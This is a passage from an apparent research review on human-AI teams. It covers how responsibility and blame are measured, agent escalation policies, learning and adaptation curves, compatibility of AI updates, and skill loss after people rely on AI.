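Whether the bookkeeper's missed check counts as a cause depends partly on whether checking was her job. Teams assign responsibility for such duties before the work starts, when they settle who must check, decide or stop the work. If something goes wrong, people assign responsibility again, as blame. Researchers measure duties by asking team members about them and observing whether the members carry them out. They measure blame mostly by asking people to judge a described failure.

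### Who thinks it is whose job

Role clarity is how well team members know, and agree on, who does what. One way to measure it is to list the steps of a job and ask each member privately who is responsible for each step. If members answered together, they would probably settle the disagreements the test is meant to find.

Suppose the bookkeeper and her manager both oversee the AI agent.

| Step | Bookkeeper's answer | Manager's answer | Who claims it |
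|---|---|---|---|
| Check the agent's drafts | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper |
| Approve large payments | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| File the tax return | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper |
| Update customer records | Bookkeeper | Manager | Both |
| Stop the agent if it goes wrong | Manager | Bookkeeper | Nobody |

They agree on three of the five steps, or 60%. Each named the bookkeeper three times and the manager twice. If they had spread those answers at random, they would have agreed 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Their agreement beyond chance is therefore (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement.

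Five steps are too few to draw strong conclusions from that number, which also combines two kinds of disagreement that are worth counting separately. When both people claim a step, they may do the work twice. If neither claims it, the agent may keep running after it has gone wrong because each person expects the other to stop it.

*Operationalizing interprofessional collaborative practice* links unclear roles in health care teams to duplicated work and missed tasks. In *Current situation, strengths and problems in intra- and interprofessional collaboration*, a study of German nursing homes, one participant complained that no physician felt responsible for prescribing physiotherapy.

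A responsibility chart can prevent some of these gaps by showing who does each step, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) advises that each step have exactly one accountable person. This matters when an AI does the work, because if both people name "the agent" for a step, they agree perfectly but no person is accountable for the result. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI cannot be entirely responsible for a decision. A survey should therefore ask separately who does a step and who is accountable for it.

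A quicker method is to ask people how often they were unclear whose job something was, as the patient questionnaire in *Developing IntegRATE* does. This measures whether people feel clear, but the bookkeeper and her manager could both feel clear about who stops the agent and still disagree.

### Whether people carry out their duties

People can agree on who is responsible and still fail to act when they should. To score whether they act, a tester needs a rule for when a person must step in. Recent frameworks for AI agents provide such rules.

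Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose a written policy that sorts an agent's actions into three tiers: those it may take alone, those it may propose but not take without a person's approval, and those it may never take. The policy also states when the agent must stop, ask for help or hand over control. In their example, agents that prepare patients to leave hospital may read charts and draft instructions, but may not sign discharge orders. The agents must refer a conflict, such as one between the medication and insurance records, to a clinician if they can't resolve it after a set number of attempts.

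Suppose 20 of 100 discharges involve a conflict that the policy requires a clinician to see. The agents refer 15 of them, and clinicians deal with 12 of those in time. The agents also refer 4 of the other 80 cases unnecessarily.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Required referrals that the agents made | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Referrals that clinicians dealt with in time | 12 / 15 = 80% |
| Required cases that got a timely human decision | 12 / 20 = 60% |
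| Unnecessary referrals | 4 / 80 = 5% |

The agents missed five cases and the clinicians missed three, so a log of referrals alone would overlook most of the failures. The same method works for handovers, and for overrides if the tester knows when the agent was wrong. Arora and colleagues developed their policy with two experienced practitioners but have not yet tested it on a working system.

Other frameworks add limits that software can check. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes authority that applies only under certain conditions, expires at a set time, can pass through only a limited number of agents, or requires several people's approval.

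A clear duty can still be impossible to perform. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow "span of control" from management and ask how many AI agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or error. Suppose the bookkeeper must check 200 drafts in two hours and a proper check takes three minutes. She can check only 40, a fifth of them, but this step would still get full marks in a survey of role clarity.

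### Ways of measuring blame

Most research on blame uses vignettes, which are short written stories. Researchers change one detail at a time and ask participants to judge the people and machines in the story. This isolates the effect of each detail, but participants have no job or reputation at stake.

The answer scale also affects what a study can measure. Some researchers have participants divide 100 points among the parties, so more blame for one means less for another. Others use a separate scale for each party, so participants can blame everyone heavily. If people rate an AI at 78 out of 100 and its user at 45, those ratings would correspond, in proportion, to about 63 and 37 points of a shared 100. Only the separate ratings can show that people blame both parties more in one story than in another.

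### The experiments on AI-Induced Human Responsibility

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four vignette experiments with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants read about a person who processed bank loans in a two-member team with either an AI or another person. In the vignette, an audit found the team responsible for a mistake but did not identify which member had made it.

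Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two team members. In some versions they imagined being on the team, and in others they judged somebody else. The table shows the share of responsibility given to the participant or the main human employee. The effect size d can be read like Hedges' g.

| Experiment | Mistake | Person judged | Share with AI teammate | Share with human teammate | d |
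|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discrimination | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified client finances | Other | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Other | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Loans clients couldn't repay | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | Discrimination | Other | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

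In every comparison, the person received more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. The increase was 7 to 13 points and similar for serious and minor harm. People assigned themselves less responsibility than they assigned others, but they still assigned themselves more when paired with an AI than with a colleague.

People don't always hold the human more responsible than the AI. In the first experiment, participants assigned 47.8 points to themselves and 52.2 to the AI, a nearly even split. Opinions about the AI teams also varied more. In the second experiment, the standard deviation for the serious mistake was 23 points with an AI teammate and 11 with a human one. Most people apparently divided responsibility between two humans fairly evenly but disagreed about how much to assign to an AI.

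Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human responsible because they see the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as more autonomous relative to an AI than relative to another person. These ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which responsibility rose on average. Two other explanations, that AI threatens people's self-worth and that people see less of a mind in it, did not account for the effect.

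The evidence for autonomy is only suggestive. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that fitted their earlier answer. An experiment that varied the AI's freedom to act would be a better test. The studies were also not preregistered, and all four involved imaginary bank loans.

### When people blame the machine

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied what the AI decided in vignettes where it hacked into bank accounts and stole money. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100.

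| What the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The method: the user only told it to make money | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

People mostly blamed whoever had chosen to hack. Giving the AI its own goal as well made no clear difference. Another experiment reversed the roles, with an AI telling a person to make money. A person who chose to hack received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. Adding a negligent developer to the story reduced the ratings for the user but barely changed those for the AI.

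An AI can't pay compensation, so blaming one creates a practical problem. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for accidents among the victim, the company that deployed an AI, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks for both of their cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

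One juror's answers show where the AI's share could go. The middle column preserves the original proportions between the three remaining parties.

| | First answer | AI's share divided in proportion | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 12% | 25% |
| Company | 40% | 47% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| AI | 15% | – | – |

Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim with a $100,000 injury would get $90,000 after the first answer, if the company took over the AI's share, and $75,000 after the second. In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or user instead of the company. In 27%, more of it went to them than under the proportional division. The 73% figure rests on the assumption that a company should take on all of its AI's fault, which people may dispute.

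People may not act in line with how they assign responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged decision-makers who had followed advice. They assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI adviser (37.8 against 35.7 points for selfish decisions, with a similar gap for generous ones). But they did not punish selfish decision-makers less when the advice had come from a human rather than an AI.

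### What people feel they caused

People can also judge their own part in an outcome without feeling that they caused it. Researchers measure the judgement with a rating scale and the feeling indirectly, through intentional binding, which is the tendency to perceive a deliberate act and its result as closer together in time than they were. If a light comes on 500 milliseconds after someone presses a switch and they estimate 450, the difference is −50 milliseconds. Researchers usually interpret a shortened interval as a sign that the person felt in control.

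In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) used both measures in an online game with 50 people. The player pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way. People underestimated the time between their key press and the computer's voice, but not the time between the voice and the movement. However, most said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and most said they had not when the computer had chosen it at random.

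Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility should prompt them to think about it, because users may not feel responsible otherwise. But nobody in the experiment moved the character directly, so it can't show how much less responsible people feel when they give an instruction instead. Earlier work that they cite found that a high level of computer assistance reduced people's sense of agency, even when it helped them reach their goal.

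Intentional binding may also be a poor measure for human-AI teams. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people pressed keys with a partner to produce a tone. Binding occurred with a human partner, whoever had caused the tone, but disappeared with a computer partner, even when people knew they had caused the tone themselves. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* likewise reports that binding tracked the sense of agency in human pairs but not in human-computer pairs.

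### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and those who built it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and the operators relied on a misleading indicator. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident.

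Elish sees the same pattern in the case of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down before the crash, but the software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

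Elish doesn't claim that these operators did nothing wrong, or that operators always take the blame. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the courts focused on its manufacturer. The operators couldn't see the malfunction, and investigators had already found the software error by the time the story became public. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often operators get too much blame.

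### Why the findings differ

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compare people who have an AI teammate with people who have a human one, while Carro and Lagnado mostly compare the person with the AI in the same story. A person can therefore receive less blame than the AI but more than they would with a human teammate, as in the first bank experiment. The results of the hacking story with the roles reversed also fit the bank results, because people blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice.

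The stories also gave different information. In the bank studies, nobody knew which member had made the mistake, so participants had to rely on their general ideas about people and AI. The hacking story identified who had chosen the crime. The choice of whom to blame probably mattered too, since participants in the bank studies could not blame the bank or the AI's developer, whereas the jurors could blame the company. None of these experiments varied all these features together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

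### Comparing duty, control, cause and blame

We can judge whether people have assigned responsibility sensibly by comparing how much blame each team member received with what that member was supposed to do, what they were able to do and what they caused.

Suppose the bookkeeper checks 40 of the 200 drafts in her two hours. The agent has misread an invoice in one of the other 160, nothing marks that draft as risky, and the firm is fined. She would have caught the mistake if she had reached it, but her manager had refused to extend the deadline. The fine required both the agent's error and the manager's deadline, so each has a Shapley share of 50%. Colleagues then divide 100 points of blame.

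| | Bookkeeper | Manager | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Check all 200 drafts | Set a workable deadline | Draft correct entries |
| Control | Time to check 40 | Could extend the deadline | Could mark unclear invoices |
| Causal share | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Blame | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Blame minus causal share | +60 | −40 | −20 |

Colleagues would have to move 60 of the 100 points to make blame match causal share. If they learn that the agent can't be held liable and divide its 30 points among the others in proportion to the blame each already has, the bookkeeper's share rises from 60% to 86% (60/70), which would make her a clear example of Elish's crumple zone.

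These mismatches call for different remedies. Her duty exceeds her control, so the firm should give her more time or fewer drafts to check. The manager's share of the blame is smaller than his share in causing the failure, so the investigation should look at the deadline as well as the person who signed the return. If someone had the power to stop the agent but no duty to do so, the firm should assign them that duty.

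One objection is that blame need not match causal share, and people disagree about what share is fair. Someone might argue that the bookkeeper accepted responsibility by signing, or that an employer should answer for everything its staff and software do. Jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study were fairly consistent about who deserved more blame, but much less so about how much. They also answered questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. When a juror's answers implied that one party was more at fault than another, the juror gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. But when the answers for two parties were identical, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

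A firm can measure the mismatches without deciding what is fair. The bookkeeper had time to check only a fifth of the drafts she was responsible for, and she received 60 points of blame for a mistake she had no realistic chance of catching. Someone who believes that the person who signs should take the blame can accept those figures and still consider the blame fair. The causal shares depend on which actions the model includes, so anyone who reports them should also publish the model.

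## How does the team change over time?

A bookkeeper who can check 40 drafts in two hours this month may be able to check 60 in the same time next summer. She and her AI agent may have improved with practice while the work stayed the same, or the team may have adjusted to a change in the agent or the work. Her own skill may have changed too, but that won't show until she works without the agent.

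Better monthly results are compatible with all of these explanations, so each kind of change needs its own measure.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots performance against practice. Improvement is usually fast at first and then slows down. One common formula assumes that every doubling of practice saves the same percentage of time:

Time in month n = time in month 1 × n^(−b)

If closing the accounts takes 20 hours in the first month and each doubling of the number of months cuts that time by 10%, b is about 0.15. The work takes 18 hours in month 2, 16.2 in month 4 and 14.6 in month 8. The monthly time falls by 2 hours between months 1 and 2, but by only 1.6 hours between months 4 and 8.

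A short trial can therefore be misleading. If the bookkeeper needs 17 hours without the agent, a two-month trial would show that the agent slows her down. But the team would need 16.9 hours in the third month, and from then on it would be faster than she is alone.

The curve also doesn't show who learned what. The bookkeeper may have got better at bookkeeping or at working with this particular agent, and the agent may have stored notes about the firm's customers. One way to separate her learning from the agent's notes is to give her a fresh copy of the agent without them. If the team then takes 17 hours instead of 14.6, the notes account for 2.4 of the 5.4 hours saved since the first month. Practice may also make people faster without making them more accurate. In most of the studies in the Max Planck reanalysis, people never learned which of their answers were right.

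### A jump and a new trend

A learning curve describes how a team improves at work that stays the same, but the work can also change permanently. If the firm starts selling abroad, for example, the bookkeeper and her agent have to deal with foreign currencies from then on. They need a new way of working, whereas after a temporary failure a team only has to get back to normal.

Organisational psychologists measure this adjustment with a discontinuous growth model, which allows a team's learning curve to break at the moment of the change. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General mental ability and two types of adaptation to unforeseen change*, applied it to people doing a complex decision task. In its simplest form, the model is

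Performance = starting level + trend × sessions since the start + jump + new trend × sessions since the change

The session count for the first trend stops at the last session before the change. The jump and the new trend apply only after the change. Here is an invented series for the bookkeeping team, in which the foreign payments arrive after the fifth session.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
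|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct entries per hour | 60 | 64 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 61 | 67 | 73 | 79 | 85 |

The team starts at 60 and gains 4 entries per session. At the change it drops by 15, from 76 to 61, and then gains 6 per session. For session 8, the model gives 60 + 4 × 4 − 15 + 6 × 2 = 73.

The average rises from 68 before the change to 73 after it, so someone who compared only the averages would miss the drop and conclude that the change had gone smoothly. A very different team could also have the same average after the change.

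| | Team A (above) | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Last session before the change | 76 | 76 |
| Jump | −15 | −3 |
| Later trend per session | +6 | 0 |
| Average after the change | 73 | 73 |
| Session 10 | 85 | 73 |

Team B hardly drops but never improves. Which team did better depends on how soon the next change comes. Over the first two sessions after the change, Team B averages 73 entries an hour and Team A averages 64. Over all five sessions their averages are equal, and after that Team A pulls ahead. If conditions change every few weeks, a small jump matters more than a steep trend. The teams also need different help. Team A could have prepared before the foreign payments arrived, while Team B needs to find out why it isn't learning.

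Lang and Bliese call the immediate loss of performance "transition adaptation" and the later relearning "reacquisition adaptation". They found that people with higher general mental ability lost more performance right after the change, but found no evidence that ability affected how well people relearned. A single "adaptability" score would not have separated these two results.

A further experiment shows how easily researchers can mistake a difference in the immediate effect of a change for a difference in relearning. Niessen and Lang (2020), in *Cognitive Control Strategies and Adaptive Performance in a Complex Work Task*, had 66 adults land simulated planes under four rules for ten rounds and under four new rules for ten more. They told half of the participants to forget the old rules and half to remember them. Those who tried to remember did worse immediately after the change and stayed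 behind. When the researchers modelled the groups as differing only in relearning, the "forget" group seemed to relearn better. When they also allowed the immediate change in performance to differ between groups, this advantage disappeared.

Anyone who reports these numbers has to state the baseline. Team A's jump is −15 compared with its previous session, but −19 compared with the 80 it would have reached in session 6 on its earlier trend. Its later trend is +6 compared with no improvement, and +2 compared with the trend before the change. Niessen and Lang compare the later trend with zero, which shows whether people relearned at all. They also add squared terms to the model, because a straight-line forecast is too optimistic when the learning curve is already flattening.

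Estimates from one team are also rough. If a team's score varies from session to session with a standard deviation of 5 points, then with five sessions on each side of the change, the estimated jump would be uncertain by about ±11 points and the later trend by about ±3 points per session. Researchers therefore fit the model to many people or teams at once.

Even a precise jump doesn't measure adaptation alone, because foreign payments may simply take longer to book. A new team that handled foreign payments from its first day would show how much of the jump comes from harder work. Testing the members separately also helps. *Team Adaptation to Discontinuous Task Change* argues that a fundamental change can make individual skills obsolete along with the team's shared ones, so people have to relearn both. For example, the bookkeeper may understand exchange rates but not know which of them the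 agent uses.

### Few studies follow a team for long

To see a jump at the time of a change and the trends before and after it, researchers need several sessions on each side of the change. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024, and sorts the research into four phases of a team's life: forming the team, learning tasks and roles, learning to work together, and long-term improvement. Most of the research concerns the two middle phases. Long-term improvement, which includes whether a team can last and adjust to new conditions, remains "significantly underexplored".

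These categories describe the phase a study examined rather than its length, so they don't show what share of studies ran long enough to measure adaptation. But the typical experiment in the Max Planck reanalysis had about 30 cases in a single session, which is only enough to measure the start of a learning curve. The drone crews' ten missions were long by comparison.

Wang and colleagues also point out that research on human learning in these teams tends to use narrow measures such as self-efficacy, people's belief in their own ability. A bookkeeper, for example, can become more confident without getting better at her job. Their review covers only human-computer interaction research, and long studies may be more common in other fields.

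### When the AI is updated

An AI teammate can change overnight without the person doing anything. Even a better model can lead to worse accounts. The bookkeeper's updated agent made fewer mistakes, but it made some of them on payments she didn't check.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this problem with a compatibility score:

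Compatibility = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model got right

The score is 1 if the update introduces no new errors, and 0 if the new model fails on every case that the old one got right. In this example, the old model is right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 88.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 |
| Old model wrong | 16 | 4 |

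The new model is still right on 72 of the 80 cases the old model got right, so compatibility is 72 / 80 = 0.9. A person who has learned exactly when to trust the old model accepts its 80 right answers and correctly does the other 20 cases herself, so the team makes no mistakes. If she works the same way after the update, she accepts 8 wrong answers. The 16 cases that the new model has learned to get right don't help, because she still does those herself. The update therefore raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 88% but lowers the team's from 100% to 92%.

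A compatibility of 0.9 is hardly better than chance here. If the new model's mistakes were unrelated to the old model's, its accuracy of about 88% would also hold on the 80 cases that the old model got right, so its expected compatibility would be 0.88. The lowest possible score is 0.85, because the new model makes only 12 mistakes in total and must therefore get at least 68 of those 80 cases right. A compatibility score means little without the new model's accuracy.

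Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of AI updates in an online game. Workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. They couldn't learn to do the task themselves, but they could learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. For each object, they either accepted Marvin's answer or gave up the chance of a reward to get the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

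Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which Marvin failed, for example, only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. Workers with the compatible update did better than workers whose AI never changed, while those with the incompatible update did worse, even though their AI had become more accurate. Their performance stabilized again after they relearned where Marvin failed.

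The payments made this result likely. A worker who always knew when to trust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 after it, so the update could add at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, while accepting one wrong answer cost 16 cents. These payments are a fair model of a hospital, where a mistake may be far worse than the effort of checking, but an incompatible update would do less harm in work where mistakes are less serious.

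Ordinary training does little to prevent the problem. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on 5,000 were better in every case, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Most updates are probably smaller changes than this, so routine ones may score higher.

Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty:

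Total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old model got right

The loss is the quantity that training is meant to minimize, and λ (lambda) sets how much extra weight new errors get. According to *Personalization in Human-AI Teams (2020)*, a larger λ will probably make the update more compatible but less accurate, because it pushes the new model towards the old one's predictions. Bansal and colleagues found that the first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little and later ones reduced it more.

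For a particular user, compatibility matters in the cases where she trusts the AI. If 5 of the 8 new errors concern large payments, which the bookkeeper always checks, only 3 are likely to go unnoticed. Her firm could measure this before switching by running both versions of the agent on last month's invoices, for which it already knows the right entries. An AI agent may answer the same question differently each time, so the firm should run each version more than once to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of the update.

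### When the partner is new

People and AI systems also have to work together without having met before. Researchers test this in games such as Overcooked, the cooking game from the experiment on AI speed. An AI that trains with copies of itself can develop habits that work only with those copies, such as always leaving onions on the same counter. Researchers therefore pair it with partners it didn't train with and measure how much of its performance remains. The numbers below are invented.

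| Soups delivered with | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 20 | 16 |
| An unfamiliar AI | 6 | 13 |
| An unfamiliar person | 8 | 14 |
| Share kept with the person | 40% | 88% |

AI 1 would score higher on a benchmark that pairs each AI with a copy of itself, but a person would do much better with AI 2. Researchers can use the score with unfamiliar AI systems as a rough warning before recruiting human players, although people may behave strangely in ways that other AI systems do not.

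In the recent experiment on AI speed, the mixed teams came last even when the AI moved at a human pace. A score from a first meeting corresponds to the jump in the growth model. To find out whether the partners then learn each other's habits, researchers have to keep the same pair together for more rounds and measure the trend.

In most workplaces, an AI joins people who already know each other. Larson (2021), in *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, studied 63 teams with a total of 149 members. Each team did one round of problem-solving and creative tasks on its own and two more with an AI newcomer called Vero, which a person secretly controlled. Vero helped some teams with the task, some with working together, and some with both.

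Teams responded worst when Vero helped only with teamwork. The lack of help with the task bothered them, since they didn't mind the teamwork advice when Vero also helped with the task. People's prior expectations of an AI teammate also influenced how the team developed its understanding of who knew what, which psychologists call a transactive memory system.

Larson's experiment compares kinds of newcomer well but can't show the effect of adding one. Every team got the newcomer, Vero, after the first round, so any later improvement could have come from practice. A single round before Vero joined also gives no trend to compare the later rounds with. A group of teams that did all three rounds without Vero would have solved both problems.

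### Taking the AI away

The withdrawal test measures what a team's human members could do alone, which the team's results can't show. Researchers let one group practise with AI, take the AI away, and compare the group's performance with that of people who never had it.

The comparison also needs a test before practice begins, because final scores alone don't show whether trainees lost skill or just learned less. Suppose trainees score 60% at the start, and those who practise alone reach 75%. If those who practised with AI then score 65% without it, they have improved, but less than the others. A score of 50% would also put them behind the others, but it would mean they had lost skill.

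Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people online and analysed the results of 1,058. Some participants practised with GPT-5, which appeared in a sidebar and would give them the answer if they asked. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, which the researchers took as a sign of giving up.

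| Experiment | People analysed | Right, after losing AI | Right, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had lost access to the AI did worse in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, though in the second experiment that difference could be due to chance.

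The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. This excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test given before practice, and the gap was 6 points.

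How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right. Those who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, almost the same as people without AI, and those who said they hadn't used it got 89%. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less willing to make an effort.

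These results don't show that using AI for 15 minutes makes people lose skill. People without AI may have done better because they had just practised on a series of problems, while anyone who copied every answer had hardly practised. Those who lost the AI without warning may also have skipped problems out of annoyance, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted until the next day. Removing the AI is itself a change in conditions, and three problems are enough to measure its immediate effect but not how quickly people relearn.

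### Consultants and doctors

A larger test of professionals found neither a loss nor a gain in skill. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), management consultants did data science tasks outside their expertise. Of the 573 who began, 487 finished, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 with only the websites that programmers normally use. Both groups got some training, then did two 90-minute tasks.

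The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction than those without it. Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it did no better than those who hadn't. An employer who judged the ChatGPT group by their earlier work would have thought they had learned data science.

Five questions are too few to detect small differences in knowledge. Participants didn't answer such questions beforehand, so the result doesn't show whether both groups learned or neither did. The experiment used GPT-4 in early 2024 and lasted hours rather than months.

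In the paper's earlier version, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, the consultants also estimated after the tasks how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven problems. For the four that it couldn't solve, those who had just worked with it gave estimates 5 to 10 points higher than the others. Several hours of practice had therefore made them worse at predicting where the AI would fail. They may have remembered how much ChatGPT helped them with the tasks, even though the tasks were designed so that it could not solve them alone.

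Evidence about people's skill after routine AI use is harder to get. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI, but these figures measure worry, not skill. A 2025 study from several medical centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues pointed to a risk that endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, lose skill after working with AI.

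Liu and colleagues describe that evidence as correlational. Budzyń and colleagues observed doctors at work rather than randomly assigning some of them to use AI. If doctors find fewer growths without AI after it arrives than they did before, they may have lost skill, but their patients or workload may also have changed. Randomly choosing which doctors get the AI first, then testing all of them without it, would give a clearer answer. Still, an observational study of real practice covers what happens to experts who use AI every day, which 15 minutes of fraction problems can't.

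### AI that leaves people more skilled

The effect on skill depends partly on how the AI is designed. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot that would give them answers, some with a tutor version that encouraged them to work on the problem, and some without AI.

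| | Practice scores, compared with no AI | Exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gives answers | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No harm found |

Both tools would have looked excellent to a school that checked only practice scores. The tutor greatly raised students' scores in practice, but that isn't evidence that they learned more. They did no worse than the other students on the exam, which shows only that the tutor didn't harm their learning.

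There is less evidence that AI can improve people's skills. Tsipursky mentions a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees retained what AI had helped them learn. New employees may gain more than students, because an AI that suggests how an experienced colleague would handle a case gives them examples they would otherwise wait months to see.

Results from programming resemble those for hints in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers. AI assistance lowered scores on a test of understanding, except when people used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. In the study of offloading, the developers who kept a good understanding of their code had also used AI to learn about unfamiliar parts. A designer could try making explanations the default, but would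 have to test whether this helps people who would rather have the answer.

### When lost skill matters

People have always stopped practising skills that machines made unnecessary, often without harm. The loss matters in a human-AI team if the person still has to check the AI or take over from it.

Checking gets worse even if the AI stays the same. If the bookkeeper's agent makes 10 errors a month and she catches 80% of them, 2 remain in the accounts. If she loses skill and catches only 60%, 4 remain. The agent would have to halve its errors, from 10 to 5, to make up for her decline. An improving agent may well do that. The accounts would then stay as accurate as before, but she would be less able to notice if a later update made the agent worse.

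Taking over when the agent is unavailable requires a different ability. Suppose she once closed the accounts by hand in 17 hours but would now need 25. If the agent is unavailable for one month a year, her lost skill adds 8 hours of work that month. In each of the other eleven months, the agent saves 2.4 hours compared with her old manual time, or about 26 hours in total, so she still saves about 18 hours over the year. The same decline would matter much more for an endoscopist whose AI stops working during an examination, because she can't make up for lost skill by taking an extra day.

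A withdrawal test should therefore match what the person will have to do. Liu and colleagues had people solve problems by themselves, which is closer to taking over than to checking. To test checking, a firm could plant errors in the agent's drafts every few months and see whether the bookkeeper catches a smaller share of them over time. To test taking over, it could have her close the accounts without the agent once a year, which would also give her some of the practice she has been missing.

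## How to build the tests, and whether the measures can be trusted

A full test of a human-AI team needs people, planted errors and months of repeated sessions, while a standalone benchmark can run overnight. Few developers will run the full test on every new model, so for most purposes they need quicker tests that involve fewer people. They also need to know how far the results of those tests apply to real teams.

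### Three tiers of tests

Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers.

| Tier | When to use it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone tests | To check an AI's basic abilities | Low |
| Surrogates for team tests, such as AI models that play the human partner | To try out changes in how an AI works with people | Moderate |
| Tests with real participants | Before release, or to set a baseline in a new field | High |

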